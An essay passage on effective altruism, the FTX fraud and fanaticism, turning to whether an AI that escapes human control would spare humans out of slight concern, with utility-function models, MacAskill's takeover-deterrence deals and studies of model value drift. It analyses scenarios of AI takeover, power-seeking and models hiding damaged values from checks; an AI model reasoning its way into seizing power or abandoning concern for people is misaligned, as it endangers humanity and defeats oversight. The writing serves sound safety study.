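FTX's customers believed it was holding their deposits, but Bankman-Fried let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend billions of dollars of their money on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison, as Confino (2024) notes in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. In the month of the sentencing, Cowen reprinted his exchange with Bankman-Fried under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

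Some evidence suggests that Sam Bankman-Fried was a sincere altruist gambling with other people's money. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing had any place in his utilitarianism. She also recalled him saying that he would flip a coin if tails destroyed the world, so long as heads made it more than twice as good. He had argued for utilitarianism as a student, when it brought him no obvious advantage.

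The fraud was probably a terrible bet even on his own principles. Suppose he thought that secretly using the $8 billion had an 80 per cent chance of preserving a $20 billion fortune for charity. The expected gain would be $16 billion, against an expected loss to customers of $1.6 billion. But this calculation leaves out the harm that discovery would do to the charities he funded and to every cause associated with him. It also relies on an estimate of 80 per cent from a man with a strong motive to overestimate it.

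He never defended himself in this way. At his trial he admitted to mistakes and denied defrauding anyone.

*The New Republic* interprets Bankman-Fried's altruism as a cover for seeking wealth and power, and reports that he admitted as much to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at *Vox*. He agreed in that exchange that the talk of ethics was mostly a front, but added that this wasn't all of it. Other evidence points to vanity or greed. FTX spent more than $100 million on property in the Bahamas, and Ellison testified that he gave up a luxury car for a Toyota Corolla because it was better for his image.

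The same article attributes to Bankman-Fried a plan to buy the island nation of Nauru as a refuge for effective altruists. The lawsuit that revealed the plan describes a memo between his brother and an officer of FTX's charitable foundation, so the plan is weaker evidence about him.

Bankman-Fried probably had mixed motives. People often want to do good, to win and to be admired at the same time, and a theory that favours huge risks in a good cause will suit someone who enjoys huge risks. The theory was neither necessary for such a crime nor enough to cause one, since plenty of fraudsters have had no interest in philosophy and thousands of effective altruists have stolen nothing. But it may have removed a scruple that would have stopped someone else. Judge Lewis Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had weighed the consequences of getting caught, discounted for how unlikely that was, against the gain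 from getting away with it, which is a calculation a purely selfish thief could also have made.

The FTX fraud illustrates what can happen when someone treats enormous losses as acceptable whenever the expected value is positive, and counts a promise to customers as just another item in the calculation. It is a poor example of fanaticism, because FTX's chance of surviving was far higher than one in a quadrillion.

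### Warnings from inside the movement

Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". He argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists disagree about what the right thing is, so he urged them to temper their ideas with pluralism and moderation. He thought most of them already did so in practice. *The train to crazy town* quotes his impression that many members' writings are "much more one-dimensional" than their actions.

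That essay takes its title from an image that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021. A passenger boards a train with the reasonable idea of doing as much good as possible, and the same reasoning takes her on to longtermism and then to much stranger conclusions. Cotra did not want to follow the reasoning all the way.

The essay uses an argument from a 1996 paper by Cowen to examine whether anyone can follow this reasoning partway and reject its extreme conclusions without being inconsistent. Suppose option A is better than option B in every way except the total amount of well-being, and we keep adding tiny amounts of well-being to B. Either B eventually becomes better, however bad it is in other respects, or each further addition comes to count for almost nothing. Effective altruists dislike the first result because it lets well-being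 override every other value. They can't easily accept the second, because their movement was founded on the idea that numbers matter. Dividing one's confidence among several moral theories doesn't help either, because the theory that assigns the largest numbers tends to dominate the average.

The essay's solution is to deny that every pair of options can be ranked. Some values have no common scale, and at some point a person has to use her judgement. One commenter thinks people can only act without principles, follow them to crazy conclusions, or follow them until the implications get too crazy. The essay's author replies that there are many other rules of thumb for when principles run out, though none is entirely satisfactory. That may not be a serious fault, since a driver can know that 100 miles an hour is too fast for a village street without knowing the highest safe speed.

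These warnings come from people who had followed the arguments a long way and then decided to limit how far they would act on them, so reflection can evidently restrain a commitment as well as enlarge it. But the movement showed less restraint in choosing whom to admire than it did in its writing. 80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career, and withdrew its endorsement only in November 2022, after FTX had failed.

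### The charge of fanaticism in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon declared that the United States would "NEVER be an effective-altruist country", and the secretary of war called the philosophy "defective altruism". According to a Hindustan Times editorial, critics call the movement fanatical, undemocratic, dangerous and cultish.

If they mean zealotry, the charge is too crude, according to the leader. Effective altruists will debate any topic, however controversial, unlike the fanatics Locke and Kant describe. They have also repeatedly been right about how fast AI would progress, and many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that appeared on their blogs years ago. This is a fair defence of the movement as a whole, though people who are willing to debate can still reach the same conclusion every time.

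The leader's own worry is closer to the philosophers' sense of the word. The leader argues that, in a crude moral arithmetic, even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today because extinction is so terrible. This is a good objection to anyone whose case depends on a small chance, but a weaker one to members who want AI development to slow down because they think the chance is large. Critics of those members would do better to argue that the members have overestimated the danger.

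The leader also appeals to a rule, which it traces from Aristotle to Rawls, that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden mistake. That is often good advice, but it can't settle what to do about long shots. Beckstead and Thomas proved that the only options are recklessness, timidity and intransitive preferences, and each has implications that most people find hard to accept.

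The most serious charge is about power. Lenin believed that intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood the workers' interests better than the workers did, and the editorial warns that people who claim to act for trillions of future lives could also end up justifying atrocities. Its main concern is that many people in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI, though it doesn't expect effective altruists to carry out mass executions. Amodei's call to slow development does not fit that description well, since a general slowdown would restrain his own company too. The decision he and his co-founders made to start a laboratory and build the technology themselves fits it better.

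## What the case suggests about an AI that cares a little

Suppose an AI escapes human control, becomes far more powerful than humanity, and mostly wants something unrelated to people. It may still care about them slightly. Researchers disagree about whether this slight concern would keep anyone alive, and effective altruists have been cited in the debate as a warning.

### Whether a trillionth would be enough

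Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in an essay that humans' broad concern for other beings is part of their particular inheritance, and that an AI will not arrive at it just by being intelligent. Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, did not dispute that in a long exchange in the essay's comments in 2023. He objected to the further suggestion that an AI with the wrong aims would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms.

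Christiano uses "kindness" more narrowly than usual, to mean giving some weight to what existing weak agents want. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping them get it. He thinks humans would together spend much more than a millionth of theirs. People do kill cows, but only when they gain something that matters to them. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he saw no good reason to expect an AI to be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

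A trillionth of an AI's resources could be a great deal for humans. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, so an AI that settled all of it could give humans ten stars with that share. If the AI had only the Sun, a trillionth of the Sun's output would be about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times as much energy as humanity now uses. But that is only about 1/450 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so people might have to live in artificial habitats.

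Sparing the Earth would also delay the AI's expansion. Christiano accepted another commenter's rough estimate that keeping the planet habitable would take a month. If the AI expects to use the stars for ten billion years and values every year equally, it loses about one part in 120 billion of what it values. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, it loses almost 1 per cent, and a trillionth of kindness would not be nearly enough to make it accept the delay.

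Humans are a single example, and every species may wrongly expect its own quirks to be common. Christiano agrees that people should not expect an AI to like art just because they do. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether that AI will be kind, so humans are not asking the question just because they happen to be kind themselves. AI systems could also become kind in their own ways, since they learn by imitating people and developers reward them for behaving kindly. Christiano concedes that a system would eventually lose its kindness if developers kept training it in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

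He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. An AI might fight a war to gain control, find that keeping people alive takes a lot of resources, or have other preferences about people that conflict with their survival. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness should not also have a trillionth of a taste for arbitrary power. Another pointed out that humans spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a small concern does little good when a larger interest works against it.

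Soares replied that there are too many ways to care about what someone wants. For example, an AI could grant every wish within a small budget, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the money could instead help them grow into creatures that understand friendship.

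Christiano thought that most people, on learning that some creatures hated their plan to help them, would try something else. He said some unreflective utilitarians might "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he called this an unusual feature of utilitarians. Soares answered that creatures might agree to every step of a process and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He added that plenty of teenagers would commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if they had the power.

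By the end, Soares had changed his view slightly. He thought the argument might support at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, which is quite different from the future Christiano had in mind.

### When kindness changes on reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website that hosted the exchange, made a different objection. He allowed that an AI of roughly human ability might be kind in something like the human way, but he expected the idea of kindness to break down as the AI thought harder and gained power. It might decide, for example, that beings deserve no special consideration just because they already exist, and care instead about all the minds that could exist. Habryka thinks he will more likely than not end up with this view himself. An AI that held it could replace people with beings it found more deserving, perhaps some idealised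 version of a human, and still regard itself as kind.

Christiano called this outlook utilitarian, since few other people treat existing and merely possible creatures alike. He doubted that humanity would give up 99 per cent of its kindness to existing creatures, given enough time to reflect. Habryka answered that impartiality was not his main point, and compared the change to what happened to people's concern for the gods. Someone who stops sacrificing to the spirits that make plants grow does so because she no longer believes they exist, not because she has become harsher.

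Another participant argued that no agent would put itself through a process whose result would horrify it, so an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection towards something recognisably kind. Habryka replied that the result might horrify humans without horrifying the AI. He said that many effective altruists deeply endorse hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, and that the reflection that led them there "feels deeply horrifying to me" but did not feel that way to them, or they would have stopped.

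Habryka's account is a good reply to the claim that a mind's approval of its own reflection makes the outcome safe for others. It is much weaker evidence about effective altruists, because it is an impression of what unnamed people endorse, which may be far from what they do. On average, even highly engaged members favour spending more on the near term than on the far future, though members are more willing than the public to accept harming a few people to benefit many. None of them has had the power to remake the world, so we can't tell from their record how they would use it.

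Habryka and Christiano also disagree about what reflection does to a utilitarian. Christiano attributes the alarming kind of help to utilitarians who have not reflected, presumably because he thinks further thought would bring them back to asking people what they want. Habryka thinks reflection leads people to the alarming conclusion. The lives described earlier include examples of both effects. Argument convinced Wise that she should not have children, and further experience and thought led her to make room for them.

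Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sided with Christiano in the exchange. He said that after reflecting he might give up copies of himself to free resources for something better, because he would accept that now. But he would probably still want to keep alive anyone who preferred to go on living, and he expected most humans to agree. He added that many agents will make bargains and binding promises before they finish reflecting, so values they would later reject may still influence what happens.

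### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, that one of these is for free people to get what they want, and that the AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. They still expect a bad result, because an agent's preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably, if they could, get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

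Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of how slight concern could go wrong. An AI might fulfil people's spiteful wishes along with their kind ones, or govern them for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. It might count all life forms almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that an AI would lose any such preference once it began to reflect and modify itself, and they do not offer these examples as predictions.

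An AI that was unsure what people wanted could leave them alone, as a commenter suggested to Soares in 2023. India does this with the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, which outsiders may not legally visit. This answers many of the examples, but it requires an AI that would rather let people live as they choose than improve their lives against their will. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that developers could in principle build an AI that tries to do what humans mean. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can do so in a hurry with current methods, which produce a system through training and leave its makers unable to read its goals.

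In his essay "An even deeper atheism", Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger from AI seriously, argues that if small differences in values lead to disaster once an agent becomes powerful enough, the differences between people should worry us too. He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which moral theories are like railway lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Under almost every theory, stealing from the poor is wrong, but the theories conflict when someone turns them into a system and applies it to cases far outside ordinary life.

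Carlsmith's best example compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it.

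Carlsmith describes the idea that humans would agree after enough reflection as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Effective altruists offer some evidence against it, since they have discussed the same arguments for years and still split into two camps over longtermism. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans, given such power, would do far better than an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. He also considers the hope that people's selfish wants would "saturate", leaving their more impartial wants to decide what happens to everything else. He asks whether, if saturation would make humans safe, an AI's wants could saturate too.

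### The form of the preference

To make that question more precise, suppose an AI divides a fixed stock of resources, with *h* going to humans and *x* to everything else it wants. Let ε be the small weight it puts on humans.

Suppose the AI gets diminishing value both from the resources *x* it spends on its other goals and from the resources *h* it gives to humans, so that it maximises log *x* + ε log *h*. It moves resources until one more unit is worth the same in either use, which happens when 1/*x* = ε/*h*, or *h* = ε*x*. Humans then get ε/(1 + ε) of the total. If ε is a hundredth, they get about 1 per cent, and if it is a trillionth, about a trillionth. Christiano's hope depends on an AI of roughly this kind.

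Suppose an AI divides resources between its own projects (*x*) and humans (*h*), and neither use has diminishing value, so it maximises *x* + ε*h*. Each unit is worth 1 to the AI when it goes to its own projects and ε when it goes to humans, so the AI keeps everything as long as ε is below 1. Humans get nothing even at ε = 0.99, when the AI cares about them almost as much as about its own projects.

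The value of one use may diminish while that of the other does not. The table covers all four combinations, with ε = 0.01.

| The AI maximises | Humans get | Out of 1,000 units | Out of 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| log *x* + ε log *h* | the share ε/(1 + ε) | 9.9 | 9,901 |
| *x* + ε*h* | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| *x* + ε log *h* | ε units, however many there are | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| log *x* + ε*h* | everything beyond the first 1/ε units | 900 | 999,900 |

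An AI might have the utility function log *x* + ε*h*, where *x* is what it keeps, *h* is what it gives to humans, and ε is the small weight it places on them. Such an AI would give away most of what it had, like the donor who gave away $54,000 of her $60,000 because there was always another poor person to help. It would also give a larger share as it became richer, even though ε stayed the same.

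Reflection could move an AI from one of these formulas to another. An AI that starts with log *x* + ε log *h* might ask why the thousandth person it helps should matter less than the first. Effective altruists ask the same question, and Bostrom's case for protecting the future assumes that the thousandth person matters just as much. If the AI accepts that answer only for people, it ends up with log *x* + ε*h*, and its mild concern for humans leads it to give them nearly everything. But it may also ask why its thousandth star should be worth less than its first. If it decides, more consistently, that neither people nor stars lose value as their number grows, it ends up with *x* + ε*h*, and humans get nothing.

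Donors can stop acting on a mild concern in the same way. Suppose someone gives £90 a year to malaria nets and £10 to a hospice near her home, then concludes that every pound should go where it does the most good. The hospice now gets nothing, though she may value its work as much as ever. Effective altruists regard this as the right way to choose between charities. An AI that reasoned similarly about all its resources could leave humanity with nothing, even if it still cared about people a little.

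The logarithm overstates how safe humans would be, because log *h* falls without limit as *h* approaches zero. The AI would therefore accept any other loss to avoid leaving humans with nothing, which is more than mild concern. A more modest version replaces log *h* with log(1 + *h*/*k*), for some fixed amount *k*. Humans then get something only if ε exceeds *k* divided by the total. If *k* is the energy humanity uses today and the total is the Sun's output, that fraction is about 1 in 20 trillion, so an ε of one trillionth would still be enough.

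Diminishing value also affects whether an AI tries to seize power. Carlsmith notes in another essay, "When 'yang' goes wrong", that an agent has much less to gain from power if extra resources soon stop mattering to it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill imagines an AI with an even chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it would need a guaranteed $500 trillion to give up the attempt. But if it values money logarithmically and would have $1 left after a failed attempt, a guaranteed $32 million would be enough.

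MacAskill therefore wants developers to offer AIs deals and train them to be cautious about resources. He admits that an AI could not sue anyone who broke a promise to it and might suspect the offer was only a test. It might also reason its way out of its caution, as Bankman-Fried did with money.

An AI with the unpromising formula *x* + ε*h* might still help humans if it could cooperate with other AIs like it. In the same interview, MacAskill discusses his colleague Tom Davidson's idea about things that many people care about a little, but not enough to pay for alone. Suppose 1,000 AIs each have ε = 0.01 and care about the same humans. None would give up a unit alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.01. But if they all agree to give one unit, each loses 1 and gains 10. The agreement works only if the AIs can trust one another and all want the same thing for humans.

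All of this assumes that an AI has settled preferences, which today's language models may not have. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 outcomes, each written in seven versions from worst to best. Models chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often because it has improved. GPT-5.4 passed this strict test in 41 per cent of cases, or 59 per cent when it reasoned first, and a smaller version did better both with and without reasoning. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the same choices to five models as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of the models' values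 held, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. A shift of that size would hardly matter if an AI's utility were log *x* + ε log *h*, but if it were *x* + ε*h*, the shift could raise ε from 0.5 to above 1, and humans would get everything instead of nothing. Reasoning may also improve a model's answers more than its values. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes models that had received extra training on mostly harmful examples. On questions about self-interest, they gave 21 percentage points fewer aligned answers than a comparison model, but only 5 points fewer after a few sentences of reasoning.

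### A reflecting person and a reflecting AI

Effective altruists mostly aim to improve welfare, and the people they help usually want the help and can refuse it, as with bednets. An AI that could remake the people it cared about would face conflicts between their welfare and their wishes much more often. In "Being nicer than Clippy", Carlsmith points out that human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a classical utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, use the atoms in those bodies for something else. He contrasts this with being "nice", which includes giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. A nice person who woke up among harmless aliens devoted to making paperclips would mostly leave them alone, even if she thought their lives were pointless.

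One participant in the 2023 exchange loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of his resources to end it. He likes chickens but would not mind a future without any. He cares a lot by the standards of animal advocacy, but chickens could still die out if he were in charge. An AI that cared about humans in the same way might refuse to let anyone suffer and see no reason for more people to be born.

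Singer's expanding circle also has a disadvantage for those already inside it. A person who extends her concern from humans to hens, and then perhaps to insects, gives humans less of her attention. An AI that began with a little concern for humans and became more impartial would have to spread that concern more widely. There are perhaps 50 billion soil nematodes for every person, so giving each even a very small weight could leave little concern for people. The effective altruists who take ants seriously have not abandoned humans, but unlike an AI, they are human and have families and neighbours.

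An AI would also need premises to reason from. The pond argument works on people who already want to save the child. Singer's account of how ethics develops likewise starts with a group whose members need one another's agreement. An AI that no longer needed anything from humans could keep what it wanted without giving them a reason and without contradicting itself.

Even an AI that wanted consistency could get it by dropping its concern for humans. People sometimes respond to inconsistency that way too, as some of the donors to Rokia did. Yudkowsky argues that a false belief about the world eventually leads to a failed prediction, but that nothing comparable corrects a mind with the wrong values. Language models do start with an advantage, because they have learned from a great deal of human writing in which people treat cruelty as bad and other people's wishes as reasons to act. Their reflection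 may therefore begin from premises much closer to ours than an alien's would.

Many things restrain people who accept demanding premises. Wise changed course because she was miserable. Other members have friends who think they are going too far, jobs they might lose, and laws against taking what belongs to others. Several of these restraints limit how much people sacrifice, and some also limit how much harm they do for a good cause. A powerful AI might not need sleep or company, and might have no reason to fear a court. It could also remove any discomfort that would have made it stop.

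An AI with only a mild concern for humans mostly wants something else, so it matters more that it would pursue its other aims without the restraints people place on one another. Carlsmith observes that people with different values can live together partly because none of them can dictate to the rest. MacAskill, writing about human rulers, thinks that people reflect better when equals argue with them, and that someone with total power would lose that correction. The same may be true of an AI that nobody can contradict.

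Other AIs might not provide the missing restraint. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six models judged dilemmas in which directly harming one person would benefit others. All six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussing it in pairs or threes than when reasoning alone. Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to outcomes, whereas the models gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial. If AIs compete for resources, those that spend nothing on humans may also outgrow the rest, unless the AIs can agree to stop competing.

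People rarely convert to an overriding commitment, so anyone who expects an AI to do so expects it to resemble a very unusual human. Simulated characters also seem hard to convert. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that the values researchers assigned to characters played by language models seldom changed over repeated conversations. Only 6.4 per cent of characters drifted, even for the least stable model and on the stricter measure. But these characters were chatting, not trying to work out what they should value.

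Christiano's argument, however, only requires an AI with the utility function log *x* + ε log *h* to keep the slight concern it started with, not for that concern to become an overriding commitment. The human evidence on this is more encouraging, since most people who meet Singer's argument go on caring about strangers roughly as much as before. But these people had thought about the matter for minutes or years, with minds they could not rewrite. Nobody knows how much of their concern would survive a thousand years of reflection and self-editing.

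An AI company could in principle improve the odds by building many systems and keeping only those in which concern for humans survived. But it would need to know what each system really valued, and a few sentences of reasoning can already hide much of the difference between a damaged model and a sound one. A mistake would also spread further than it does among people. If one person in a hundred reasons her way to an extreme conclusion, the other ninety-nine can argue with her or stop her. But if a company runs a million copies of the same model and one reaches such a conclusion, the others may well have reached it too.
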